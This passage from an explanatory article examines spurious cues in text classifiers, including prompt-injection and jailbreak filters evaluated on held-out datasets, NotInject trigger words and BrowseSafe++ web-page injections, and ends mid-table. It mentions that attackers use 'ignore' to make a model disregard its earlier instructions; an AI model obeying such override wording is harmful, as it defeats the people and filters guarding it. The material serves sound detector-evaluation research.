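The Deepset row shows why accuracy on a held-out dataset should be compared with the accuracy of a filter trained on that dataset. The held-out accuracy was 77.7%, and a filter trained on Deepset did hardly better, so little of the shortfall comes from a failure to transfer. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports a similar case. Its filter scored 87.5 out of 100 on the dataset it was trained on and 70.0 on another, ToxicChat. A plain classifier of the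 same size trained on ToxicChat scored only 74.5 there, so most of the drop reflects a harder test.

Leaving out a dataset can also make a filter look worse than the one a company would use. Without Enron, the emails left in Fomin's training data come largely from two collections of attacks, so the filter could learn to associate emails with attacks. It wrongly flagged 17.4% of Enron's messages. The finished filter would train on Enron too and would learn that most emails are harmless.

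Another weakness of the overall figure of 0.912 is that it comes from ranking prompts by scores from 17 different classifiers, and a score of 0.6 from one may mean the same as 0.3 from another. Some of the drop could come from these mismatched scales. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation called Gate AI that tests this directly by checking whether an alarm threshold still works on a held-out dataset.

 

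Gate AI also removes prompts that appear in more than one dataset, because otherwise the classifier could be tested on prompts it was trained on. In Fomin's collection, 10.5% of prompts appeared in more than one dataset, and all of them were harmless.

### A score for each feature

Holding out a dataset can show that a filter depends on its sources, but not which cues are responsible. To identify them, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This second neural network converts a language model's vector for each text into a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero. Researchers hope that each number, called a feature, represents one recognizable property, such as role play or email layout.

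Fomin then trained a logistic regression on these features and compared each feature's coefficient with the coefficients it received when one dataset was missing. The retention score of feature *j* is the smallest of these ratios:

r(j) = min over all datasets *i* of [ w(j) without dataset *i* / w(j) with all datasets ]

A score near 1 means no single dataset is essential to the feature's weight. A score near 0 means the weight almost vanishes without one dataset, and a negative score means the feature counts for the other label without it.

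The three invented collections give an example. When a model has a single yes-or-no feature and no penalty on large coefficients, the feature's coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio. Of the 200 malicious prompts, 110 have a colon and 90 don't. Of the 200 harmless ones, 50 have a colon and 150 don't. The coefficient is therefore ln[(110/90) / (50/150)] = 1.30.

| Left out | Malicious with a colon | Harmless with a colon | Coefficient | Ratio |
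|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 110 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 1.30 | |
| A | 20 of 100 | 50 of 200 | −0.29 | −0.22 |
| B | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 3.58 | 2.76 |
| C | 110 of 200 | 30 of 100 | 1.05 | 0.81 |

The smallest ratio is −0.22, so the colon's retention score is −0.22. Without A's subject lines, the colon changes sides.

Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its score is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 (28%) fell below this cutoff for Llama and 22 (44%) for Google's Gemma 3 27B. The cutoff is arbitrary. For Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 would flag 14% of the features and one of 0.7 would flag 56%. Coefficients changed sign less often, in 21 of the 200 largest features.

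Of Llama's 14 flagged features, eight were active at similar rates in malicious and harmless prompts. The other six were at least 1.5 times as common in malicious prompts, so comparing their rates in the two classes would have made them look like good evidence of an attack. Eleven of the 14 depended on three datasets that contain only attacks, and one of these, Mosscap, accounted for six.

Fomin says little about what the flagged features represent. The examples given are email formatting that identifies Enron and code patterns that identify particular injection datasets. Both concern the form of a prompt, and punctuation probably contributes to both, since headers contain colons and code contains brackets. But Fomin doesn't measure punctuation separately and reports no result for pronouns. Researchers could calculate the retention score for the rates of "you", commas and question marks in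 the same prompts, since it needs only a linear classifier's coefficients.

The 14 features also don't explain why the filter did worse on unfamiliar datasets. When Fomin switched them off, the average area under the curve changed by only 0.1 points, presumably because other features carried the same information, as "hp" and "edu" did for "george" in Spambase. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried closed the gap either.

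### Genuine cues with low scores, artefacts with high ones

The retention score measures whether a cue's weight depends on one dataset, so a low score alone can't show whether the cue is an artefact. In Mosscap, for example, a request to reveal a password is a large part of what makes a prompt an attack. If no other dataset contains such requests, a feature that detects them will lose its weight when Mosscap is left out and score near zero. The fixed message that Fomin put in front of every Mosscap prompt will also score low, but it appears there only because of how Fomin built the collection.

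An artefact can also survive this test if all the datasets share it. One of the malicious prompts that Fomin prints is an order to suggest ways of getting firearms illegally, while one of the harmless prompts is a question about hardwood and softwood. If every malicious dataset consisted mainly of orders and every harmless one mainly of questions, a missing question mark would count as evidence of an attack whichever dataset was left out, and the cue's score would be close to 1. The filter would still misclassify malicious prompts phrased as questions, such as a polite question about how to build a bomb.

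Partial overlap between datasets can also hide poor generalisation. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful help, so when one is held out, the training data still includes similar prompts from the other. Fomin's filter detected 71% of the two datasets' prompts when one dataset was held out, but only 45% when both were.

The formula also doesn't flag coefficients that grow. Leaving out B nearly triples the colon's coefficient, because B is the only collection in which malicious and harmless prompts come from the same source, and in B the colon is slightly more common in harmless prompts. If that had been the only large change, the colon would have passed the test. Analysts should therefore look at all the ratios, not only the smallest.

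### Words that matter in one dataset but not another

*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) also compares datasets, but without training a new model each time. It applies one BERT classifier to two collections of reviews and measures how much weight the classifier gives each word when forming the vector it uses for prediction. The weights are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 in each collection, then one is subtracted from the other. If "Spielberg" scores 0.9 in film reviews and 0.2 in restaurant reviews (invented numbers), the difference of 0.7 marks it as possibly spurious. "Great" would score high in both, so it would not be flagged.

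Most function words and punctuation marks would also pass this test, since they occur in nearly every kind of review. The method is good at finding names and product words, but it would miss a comma that skewed the model's predictions equally in both collections.

The comparison also flags words that are good evidence. "Delicious" is important in restaurant reviews and rare in film reviews, just as requests for a password were important in Mosscap. Wang, Yang and colleagues therefore replaced each flagged word with synonyms and kept it on the list only if the classifier's accuracy changed enough. In one review of a kitchen product, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

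Three crowdworkers checked the results by judging whether each word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that they confirmed as shortcuts.

| Reviews | Most important words (%) | After comparing datasets (%) | After trying synonyms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Businesses (Yelp) | 18 | 30 | 56 |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78 | 100 | 100 |

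Comparing datasets alone was almost useless for films, since 96% of the suspected words were not confirmed. It worked far better for kitchen products, where the important words included brand names such as "Cuisinart". The synonym step helped most with films, but it is hard to apply to cues such as "not", "she" and the comma, which have no real synonyms.

One function word, "cannot", did make the list of confirmed shortcuts for Yelp. The crowdworkers evidently thought it didn't determine the sentiment of the sentences they saw, perhaps because people write both "cannot recommend" and "cannot wait to return". Like "not", it is still useful in context.

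Another of their experiments sorted short biographies into surgeons and other physicians. An earlier team had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to encourage models to rely on gender. The method's ten highest-ranked words included "she", "her", "he" and "his". This is good evidence that the method can find pronouns when they are strong shortcuts, but the researchers don't describe a second collection of biographies, so the comparison between datasets may not have contributed to this result.

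Testing on a second collection might not have revealed the problem with the pronouns anyway. Most surgeons are men, so "he" would probably correlate with "surgeon" in any representative set of biographies. The pronoun could therefore pass every hold-out test even though it doesn't describe the person's work.

### Filters that react to "ignore"

Another way to test a filter is to collect harmless texts that contain the suspected cue. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, did this for words typical of prompt injections, such as "ignore", which attackers use to tell a model to disregard its earlier instructions. They looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in harmless prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise then narrowed the list to 113 trigger words. Their dataset, NotInject, has 339 harmless prompts, each containing one, two or three of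 these words.

| Filter | Attacks caught (%) | Ordinary harmless prompts passed (%) | NotInject prompts passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 97.1 | 26.8 | 0.9 |
| Deepset | 91.5 | 34.1 | 5.3 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 48.6 | 86.2 | 56.6 |
| LakeraGuard | 53.2 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28.3 | 95.2 | 99.7 |

The last column is hard to interpret without the others, because a filter that let everything through would score 100% on NotInject, and Llama Guard 3 lets nearly everything through. PromptGuard blocked almost every NotInject prompt, but it also blocked nearly three quarters of ordinary harmless prompts, so trigger words can't be its only problem. ProtectAI v2 gives the clearest evidence of a trigger-word effect. It passed 86.2% of ordinary prompts but only 56.6% of NotInject prompts, including 76% of those with one trigger word and 48% of those with two.

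Like "not" in film reviews, "ignore" is useful but not sufficient. A filter that treats it as sufficient will mistake a programmer for an attacker when they ask whether they can ignore a warning in their code.

NotInject can't show whether filters make the same mistake with "you" or a colon, because its makers removed common words that don't suggest an attack. Another test by Li and Liu could. They gave their own filter every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and treated any it classified as an attack as a sign of bias. A comma by itself is harmless, so this would be a quick check on punctuation, although a filter may behave strangely on a text that consists of one comma. Li and Liu don't report which tokens the filter classified as attacks.

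Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) come closer to the question of style in *False Sense of Security*. They trained filters on the internal vectors of language models, then had GPT-4o make malicious prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions became one about bread. Filters trained on the original attacks still flagged most of the harmless versions, but the false alarms largely disappeared when GPT-4o rephrased these versions. The table gives the share of harmless versions of AdvBench prompts that the filters classified as harmless.

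| Language model behind the filter | Original phrasing (%) | New phrasing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The filters had evidently learned the phrasing of AdvBench's requests as well as their content. The experiment doesn't show which part of the phrasing mattered, since a paraphrase can change function words, word order and punctuation at once. It may also exaggerate the effect, because the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, which a language model largely wrote, and GPT-4o's paraphrases may have resembled those prompts.

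The test data can change which type of filter seems best. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found that transformers did best on the main out-of-domain test, while a simple word-based model was unexpectedly competitive on prompts chosen to resemble attacks. *CAPTURE* (2025) places trigger words from NotInject in harmless requests about programming, films and stocks, which give a filter more context for judging them.

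False alarms remain common in newer systems. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests filters on 38,675 pairs of web pages, each pairing a page that contains an injection with a harmless control. Because every attack has a control, the collection avoids the single-class problem that made Fomin's datasets easy to exploit. The highest-scoring general-purpose model still flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of the harmless pages, depending on the input format.

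## Which experiments tell a genuine cue from an artefact?

Testing a model on held-out datasets can't show why a particular cue and label go together. To find out, researchers have to change the text the model learns from, the texts they compare, the cue itself or the conditions under which people write.

### Remove the cue and train again

The simplest experiment is to remove a cue and see how far accuracy falls. The result depends heavily on whether the researchers then retrain the model. In *Nightmare at test time*, Søgaard, de Lhoneux and Augenstein (2018) removed punctuation, with and without retraining, to test parsers, which are programs that work out how the words in a sentence depend on one another grammatically. The table gives the percentage of words in newspaper text that one parser analysed correctly. For the last column, the researchers inserted dots and commas at random, each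 with a probability of 5% per word.

| Parser | Normal text | Dots and commas deleted | Extra dots and commas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with punctuation | 91.8 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
| Trained to ignore dots and commas | 89.8 | 89.8 | 89.8 |

Deleting punctuation only from the test sentences lowered the first parser's score by 4.9 points. But a parser that had never used dots or commas was only 2.0 points worse than the first parser on normal text, so the words must contain much of the same information. The other 2.9 points have two possible causes. The first parser may have relied on marks it didn't need, or it may have done badly on unpunctuated text because it had never processed any. Deleting the marks only at test time can't separate these two causes.

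Unfamiliar input can by itself sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, blanked out a random 90% of every picture given to an image classifier, and its accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. When they trained a new classifier on pictures altered in the same way, it reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the pictures being unlike the original training data, not from the missing information.

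The same doubt applies when researchers blank out vectors inside a model. Chauhan and colleagues found that, at one early layer of GPT-2, accuracy was high when they kept only the question mark's vector. It was low when they blanked only the full stops, keeping the question mark's vector and those of all the words. The model had strictly more information in the second case, so missing information can't fully explain the low accuracy.

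Retraining avoids this problem but produces a different model, so the result shows what a model can learn from the remaining text, not how the original one worked. If accuracy falls, Hooker and colleagues consider it very likely that the removed features were informative. If it doesn't, either the features were uninformative or others carried the same information. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) adds that the original model may not have used some useful features, which the new model can learn from the remaining data. So if accuracy stays the same after retraining without "I", the original classifier may still have relied on it.

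A fall in accuracy when a cue is removed does not show that the cue is genuine. Removing "not" from film reviews should lower accuracy, but so should removing the extra spaces before full stops in HC3, which are an artefact. Also testing the models with and without the cue on another collection is more informative. If the model without the cue does worse on the original collection but better on the new one, the cue was misleading in the new collection.

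Commas help mark the structure of a sentence, but even a genuine cue like this can mislead a parser. The parser that ignored dots and commas did better than the one that used them on informal sentences from three of four web sources, though the gain exceeded one point only for football discussions.

Removing a cue also has to remove the information it carries. Replacing every "I" with a placeholder hides the word but not its rate, because a model can count the placeholders. Using one placeholder for all pronouns hides which pronoun the writer chose but still reveals how many there were. The safest way to remove commas is to delete them from both classes in the training and test texts.

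### Train on the cue alone

The opposite experiment removes everything except the cue, as when Liusie and colleagues trained BERT on shuffled stop words. *NLI Data Sanity Check* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2021) similarly uses corrupted data to assess whether a dataset is suitable for testing a model's understanding of meaning. If a model still predicts the right labels after the corruption has destroyed the meaning, it can succeed on that dataset without understanding.

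If a model trained only on the cue is highly accurate, the cue predicts the label in this collection. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, emphasize that this accuracy doesn't show what a model trained on full texts uses, because that is a different model.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, demonstrated the difference for natural language inference. Their hypothesis-only model classified 70% of SNLI examples correctly, compared with 91% for the model that also saw the premises. They then took examples that a simpler model had classified correctly and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking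 the ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara.

A model that used only the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong every time. The full model was right in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of label change, but in only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise). Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that success on partial input is a warning sign rather than proof that the full model ignores the rest. That seems right, but their statement that accuracy was consistently above 70% does not hold for the change from neutral to entailment, where the model may well have relied on the hypothesis.

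A cue that gives low accuracy on its own can still be part of an artefact. For example, half of the fake reviews in a collection might have many "I"s and few commas, and the other half few "I"s and many commas, while the honest reviews are split evenly between many of both and few of both. Each cue alone would be useless, but the two together would identify every fake.

### Compare texts of the same kind

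Neither experiment explains why a cue predicts the label, but a matched comparison can rule out some explanations. An analyst pairs each text in one class with a text in the other that has the same genre, topic, length and source, then calculates the average difference in, say, comma rate. If the difference disappears, the classes probably differed in commas only because they differed in those properties. If it persists, the cause may be the label or something the analyst didn't match.

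Matching texts by subject can also hide a real effect. In a study by Tuck and colleagues, students used "I" and "me" more in sad stories than in happy ones. If depression also leads people to choose sad subjects, matching will remove the part of the link between "I" and depression that comes from this choice. An analyst studying whether depression changes a writer's style should remove that part, but one who only wants to find depressed people might keep it.

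In collections such as ISOT, where no source has texts in both classes, an analyst can match topics and lengths but not the source.

### Matching sentences around a single word

Wang and Culotta's *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, the paper with the "spielberg" example, applies matching to individual words. They start with a logistic regression and select the words with the largest coefficients, between 270 and 366 per dataset. For each sentence *s* that contains a chosen word *w*, a program removes *w* and keeps up to five words on either side. It converts this context into a vector with BERT and looks for the most similar context among sentences without *w*. The effect of the word is then

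τ(w) = (1/N) Σ [ y(s) − y(s*) ]

Here *N* is the number of sentences with the word, *s\** is the best match for *s*, and *y* is 1 for a positive label and −1 for a negative one. Suppose four positive sentences contain "refreshing", and their best matches are three negative sentences and one positive sentence. Each negative match contributes 2 and the positive match 0, so τ is 6/4 = 1.5. If four positive sentences with "spielberg" all have positive matches, τ is 0.

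One match pairs "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" with "it works under the direction of kevin", and both sentences are positive. Another pairs the positive "it's refreshing to see a movie that" with the negative "it's rare to see a movie that". The second match shows a weakness in the method, because a sentence that begins "it's rare to see a movie that" can end in praise or criticism, and the words that made it negative may lie outside the part the program compared.

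Matches vary in quality, so Wang and Culotta don't rely on τ alone. They had two people label some of the words as genuine or spurious, with 96% agreement. They then trained a second logistic regression to predict these labels from τ, the word's original coefficient and measures of how similar the matched contexts were. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for this word classifier.

| Sentences from | Labelled words | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset for the task |
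|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 264 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle Store reviews | 219 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | 113 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Tweets, toxic or not | 117 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

The results are clearly better than guessing, but far from good enough to replace human judgement. Moving to the other dataset lowered the mean only slightly, from 0.736 to 0.728. The individual differences are uncertain because there are so few words. According to the paper's text, the move did harm on tweets, but its table shows a gain for tweets and the largest loss for Wikipedia comments. The experiments also didn't test transfer from sentiment to toxicity, so we don't know whether the classifier would work on a wholly different task.

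### Does matching work for "I"?

When Wang and Culotta trained the word classifier on the other dataset, it ranked "us" among the five words most likely to be spurious in Kindle reviews, and "between" and "rather" among the five most likely in tweets. This is plausible, because none of the three normally makes a review favourable or a tweet toxic. But most of the words the classifier learned from are content words, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it judges pronouns.

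The first difficulty with "I" is finding texts without it. If "I" makes up 5% of words and each word is independent of the others, about 36% of 20-word sentences will lack it, but only one 200-word text in about 29,000 will. Real writers are less uniform, and some long texts do contain no "I", but these are probably different kinds of text, such as a description of a hotel instead of the story of a stay.

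Statisticians call the missing condition overlap: for every context, there must be some chance that the word occurs and some chance that it doesn't. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, explain what happens when overlap is poor. A common alternative to matching estimates P(X), the probability that a text with context *X* contains the word, and then calculates

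effect = (1/n) Σ [ T/P(X) − (1 − T)/(1 − P(X)) ] × Y

*T* is 1 if the text contains the word and 0 if it doesn't, *Y* is the label, and *n* is the number of texts. In a context where P(X) is 0.99, a text with the word has a weight of about 1, and a text without it has a weight of −100. The estimate for "I" could therefore depend on a few unusual texts.

Bansal and Sharma tested several estimators on data where they knew the true effect. With DistilBERT and an effect of 0.30, this method's error fell by more than half when overlap rose from 1% to 10%. The error of their own estimator, which learns the weights directly, fell by more than 90%. At 1% overlap, it was only slightly better than comparing the trained model's predictions for texts with and without the cue. With BERT, its average error at 1% overlap was much smaller, but the results varied widely. So better estimators can help with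 a word like "I", but they can't reliably make up for missing comparisons.

The second difficulty arises when labels describe the writer. Suppose a sentence with "I" by a depressed writer matches a sentence with "we" by someone in the comparison group. Because the labels differ, the pair increases the estimated effect of "I", whether depression influenced the pronoun or the two groups came from different forums. For such labels, τ measures a correlation within similar contexts, which may be genuine signal, an artefact or both.

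A planted cue would be a fair test of whether the matching method can handle function words. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) adds "as", "also", "am" and "an" at random to positive reviews in the training data. Logistic regression then ranks these four words at the top in three collections of reviews. Because the words are known to be spurious, anyone using a matching method could check whether it marks them as such. Wang and Culotta don't report such a check.

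### Edit the cue, then relabel the text

An edit test doesn't depend on finding a similar text, because the analyst makes one. The analyst changes "I" to "we", or deletes a comma, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. People who don't know the original label then label the edited text. The two results have to be read together:

| | People keep the label | People change the label |
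|---|---|---|
| Prediction stays the same | The model rightly ignored the edit | The model missed a relevant change |
| Prediction changes | The model relied on something irrelevant | The model reacted to a relevant change |

Unless someone relabels the edited texts, an analyst can't distinguish a model's harmful reaction to a comma from a proper reaction to "not". In Srikanth and Rudinger's study, one researcher edited each example and the other labelled it without seeing the intended answer. Their agreement on the SNLI examples, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the three labels were equally common, they agreed on about 85% of these examples. Some of a model's apparent errors on edited texts may therefore be cases where people would also disagree about the label.

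Edits can also change predictions by making a text odd, so it helps to add control edits, such as replacing a neutral noun with a synonym. For tasks with two-part inputs, Elazar and colleagues avoid odd text by replacing one part with a part from another example. For instance, "The other men were shuffled around" has nothing to do with "The dog barked", so a model that uses both should answer "neutral". The researchers checked 50 swapped examples from each of ten datasets by hand, and the correct answer changed as expected in 92% to 100% of them. The test showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 relied less on the full input when its prompt contained more worked examples, even though its accuracy on ordinary test data rose. This method doesn't work for punctuation, because a comma isn't a separable part of the input.

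Editing the cue alone is also the wrong test for "not". Joshi and colleagues point out that it shows only whether the cue is necessary for the prediction. To test whether a model treats "not" as sufficient, the analyst must keep it and change the words around it, which introduces new difficulties.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the risk with another cue, word overlap between two sentences. They tested a large RoBERTa model on two sets of sentence pairs with high overlap in which the second sentence didn't follow from the first. The model was right for 93.6% of the pairs from MultiNLI and 56.2% of those from HANS, a purpose-built test. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so the lower score may reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on shared words.

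Broader edits are even harder to interpret. Wang and Culotta (2020) report in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* that an ordinary classifier's accuracy dropped by 10% to 37% on counterfactual samples, which people had written by making small changes that reverse the label. Such a drop is good evidence that the classifier relied on something the editors left unchanged, but it doesn't identify the cue.

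When a label describes a text's source, relabelling the text after an edit doesn't help, because the edit doesn't change who wrote it. Editing the commas can still show that the classifier uses them, but not whether it should use them.

### Ask the same people to write again

When the label describes the source, researchers can instead change the source's circumstances and measure whether the cue changes. For deception, the same people write an honest text and a dishonest one, as in most of Newman and colleagues' studies. For authorship, the same writers take on new topics and genres, and the researchers compare their unedited drafts. If one writer uses more commas than another in every condition, editing and subject matter can't explain the difference. For AI detection, people and models receive the same assignment.

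Researchers can't assign people to be depressed, but they could give the same people the same writing task during better and worse periods. If "I" became more frequent whenever symptoms worsened, stable differences between people, such as gender or willingness to disclose a diagnosis, couldn't explain the increase. Life events still could, since a bereavement may both worsen someone's mood and give them a reason to write about themselves.

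Using the same writers also makes the comparison more precise. The standard error of the average difference between *n* pairs of texts is

σ × √( 2(1 − ρ) / n )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the cue's rate, and ρ is the correlation between the rates in the two texts of a pair. If the texts come from unrelated writers, ρ is about zero. If the same person writes both and their habits raise ρ to 0.5, half as many pairs are needed for the same precision.

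The design can still give misleading results if the two tasks differ in more than the label. Workers who write fakes for a dollar and honest reviews for nothing may put less effort into the honest ones. Both tasks should have the same pay, length and form, and half the writers should start with each task. The results apply only to the kind of lie or assignment studied.

### A worked audit

The numbers in this audit are invented. A travel company has collected 1,000 honest reviews by guests on its website and 1,000 fake ones by paid workers. Its classifier is 88% accurate on a random test set. The most important features are "I", which the classifier treats as evidence that a review is fake, and the comma, which it treats as evidence that a review is honest.

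| Per 100 words | Honest reviews | Fake reviews | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 4.0 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Commas | 6.0 | 4.4 | 2.0 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, all cues follow bell curves and vary independently within each class, and the classifier weights them in the best possible way. If the average rates of a cue in the two classes are *d* standard deviations apart, a classifier that uses only this cue has an accuracy of

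Φ(d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above its average.

**Retraining.** When the analysts delete the commas from the test reviews only, accuracy drops from 88% to 77%. The classifier catches 98% of the fakes but recognizes only 56% of the honest reviews, because a review without commas looks like an extreme case of a fake. When the analysts instead retrain the classifier without commas, accuracy is 87%, or 86% if they also remove "I". The other features are therefore almost enough to match the original accuracy on this collection, and the drop to 77% mostly reflects the unnatural test reviews. These results don't yet show whether either cue is genuine.

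**Training on the cues alone.** For "I", *d* is 1.2/2.0 = 0.6, which gives an accuracy of 62%. For commas, *d* is 0.8 and accuracy is 66%. Together, the cues give a *d* of √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0 and an accuracy of 69%. Both cues therefore predict the label in this collection, but the reason is still unknown.

The analysts match 600 fake reviews one-to-one with honest reviews of the same hotel that have the same star rating and a similar length. The gap in the use of "I" barely changes, from 1.2 to 1.1 per 100 words. The gap in commas shrinks from 1.6 to 0.9, so differences in hotel, rating and length account for almost half of it. The rest could come from lying or from differences between guests and paid workers. Further matching can't separate these two explanations, because guests wrote all the honest reviews and workers wrote all the fakes.

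**Editing.** In reviews of about 150 words, the analysts change three "I"s to "we", adjusting the grammar where necessary, and 5% of the predictions change. Deleting three optional commas changes 7%, while control edits change 1%, so the classifier uses both cues. The analysts don't ask anyone to relabel the reviews, because a fake review written by a paid worker is still fake after these edits.

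**New texts from the same writers.** Finally, 300 of the paid workers each write an honest review of a hotel where they have stayed and a fake review of another, in random order and for the same pay. The table compares the gaps. The last two rows have a margin of error of about ±0.2, assuming ρ is 0.5 for the workers and zero for the matched pairs.

| Fake minus honest, per 100 words | "I" | Commas |
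|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 1.2 | −1.6 |
| Matched pairs | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| Same writers | 0.8 | −0.1 |

The workers use about as few commas when they are honest as when they lie. The comma is therefore an artefact here, which mainly separates guests from paid workers, though differences in hotels, ratings and lengths also contribute. Lying does seem to increase the use of "I", but by less than the original gap suggested. About two thirds of that gap remains when the same person writes both reviews. With a gap of 0.8 instead of 1.2, "I" alone would identify 58% of reviews correctly instead of 62%.

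That 58% applies to paid workers who follow these instructions. A hotel owner posing as a family on holiday might prefer "we". The company would need to collect such fakes separately to find out.

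## What happens when the cue is removed or balanced away?

In the invented audit, the travel company learned that "I" is partly genuine and the comma is an artefact. A simpler classifier that used only these two cues, with the best weights for the original reviews, would call 31% of the honest reviews fake. It would call 56% fake among reviews by honest guests who used as few commas as the paid workers, so keeping an artefact mainly harms people who happen to write like the other class.

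Suppose the company got the two verdicts the wrong way round and kept only the comma. On the original reviews, this would have looked like the right choice, because the comma alone is more accurate there than "I" alone. But on honest and fake reviews by the same workers, the comma would get only 51% right, against 58% for "I".

Published research contains similar mistakes. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) lists "not" among the words in film reviews that human annotators confirmed as having no effect on the label. The paper mentions masking such words as an option, but a reader who saw "The film was [MASK] good" couldn't tell whether the original said "not good" or "very good".

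### Balancing "!!" and word overlap

Joshi and colleagues tested what balancing and erasure do to different kinds of cue in natural language inference. They edited MultiNLI so that a quarter of the hypotheses ended in "!!" and 90% of these examples were neutral. They compared this cue with two that matter to the label, word overlap (the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise) and, in some tests, negation. In a small sample that they edited and labelled themselves, replacing a negation changed the label about 80% of the time, replacing overlapping words changed it about 70% of the time, and changing the punctuation never changed it.

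Balancing means choosing or weighting the training examples so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Among 1,200 examples in these proportions, 300 have "!!" and 270 of those are neutral. If the other 30 divide evenly between the two remaining labels, keeping 15 examples of each label balances the cue but discards 255 of the 300. Giving each neutral example with "!!" 1/18 the weight of the others also balances the cue, and keeps all 300. The loss from discarding examples can be serious for a natural cue. In the MultiNLI training set mentioned earlier, only 1,521 hypotheses that follow from their premise contain one of four negation words, so balancing those words by discarding examples would leave at most about 4,600 examples that contain them.

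Joshi and colleagues balanced the labels separately among examples with and without "!!", and among those with overlap above 80% and below 20%. For each feature, they then trained a large RoBERTa model on one group and tested it on the other. Accuracy hardly depended on whether the examples had "!!". But models trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially where the hypothesis followed from the premise, even though overlap didn't predict the label in the training data.

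This is probably because the two overlap groups require different knowledge. A model needs to know synonyms to see that a cold "whole week" implies a cold "entire week", and some geography to see that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place. A developer would normally train on both groups, so the experiment doesn't show that balancing is useless for cues that matter. Joshi and colleagues think balancing generally helps, because it gives more weight to rare combinations such as double negation.

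### Erasing a cue from the model's vectors

Erasure changes the vector that a trained model computes for each text. Joshi and colleagues used a method called iterative null-space projection on models they had trained on balanced data. A linear classifier, or probe, first learns to detect the cue from the vector *x*. The probe's coefficients form a direction *w*, and the method removes the part of *x* that lies along it:

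x′ = x − [ (x · w) / (w · w) ] w

If *x* is (3, 4) and *w* is (1, 1), then x′ is (−0.5, 0.5). The product of x′ and *w* is now zero for every text, so this probe can no longer tell texts apart. A new probe then searches for remaining traces of the cue, and the process repeats.

Erasing "!!" had no significant effect on the model's performance on the inference task. Erasing word overlap took about 300 rounds, and at about that point accuracy dropped sharply on high-overlap pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise. When negation was erased, accuracy held up much longer and then dropped suddenly.

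Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model combines words. If part of the vector represents "not good", a probe can use that part to detect "not". Removing every trace of "not" therefore eventually removes "not good" as well. "!!" doesn't combine with anything that matters to the label, so it can be removed without losing anything useful. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't explain why accuracy held up longer for negation than for overlap.

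For the same reason, a cue that remains detectable after balancing doesn't mean that balancing failed. A model that handles "not good" correctly has to keep some information about "not". Joshi and colleagues measured how much the vectors help compress a record of which texts contain the cue. Balancing reduced this figure from 47.6 to 10.2 for "!!", but it stayed at 2.6 for negation and went from 3.5 to 3.6 for overlap.

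*UNMASK* reports accuracy under a different erasure method, which removed cues including overlap and negation. BERT lost about 15 points on MultiNLI. On SNLI, BERT's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 62.6%, while RoBERTa's fell only from 84.3% to 82.3%, so the size of the drop also depends heavily on the model.

### Adding the missing examples

Wang and Culotta add generated counterfactuals to the training data instead of removing examples. A program finds words that probably determine a review's sentiment, replaces them with antonyms and reverses the label. It turns the negative review "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" into a positive one in which the book sounds interesting, so "free" occurs once with each label. After retraining, the coefficient of "free" shrank from −1.41 to −0.92, while that of "awesome" grew from 0.58 to 1.84. The coefficients of commas and pronouns should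 shrink too, because the program copies these features unchanged, and nobody has to identify them as artefacts first.

The table gives the accuracy of logistic regressions on ordinary test reviews and on versions that people had edited slightly to reverse the sentiment.

| Training data | Films, ordinary (%) | Films, edited (%) | Kindle, ordinary (%) | Kindle, edited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
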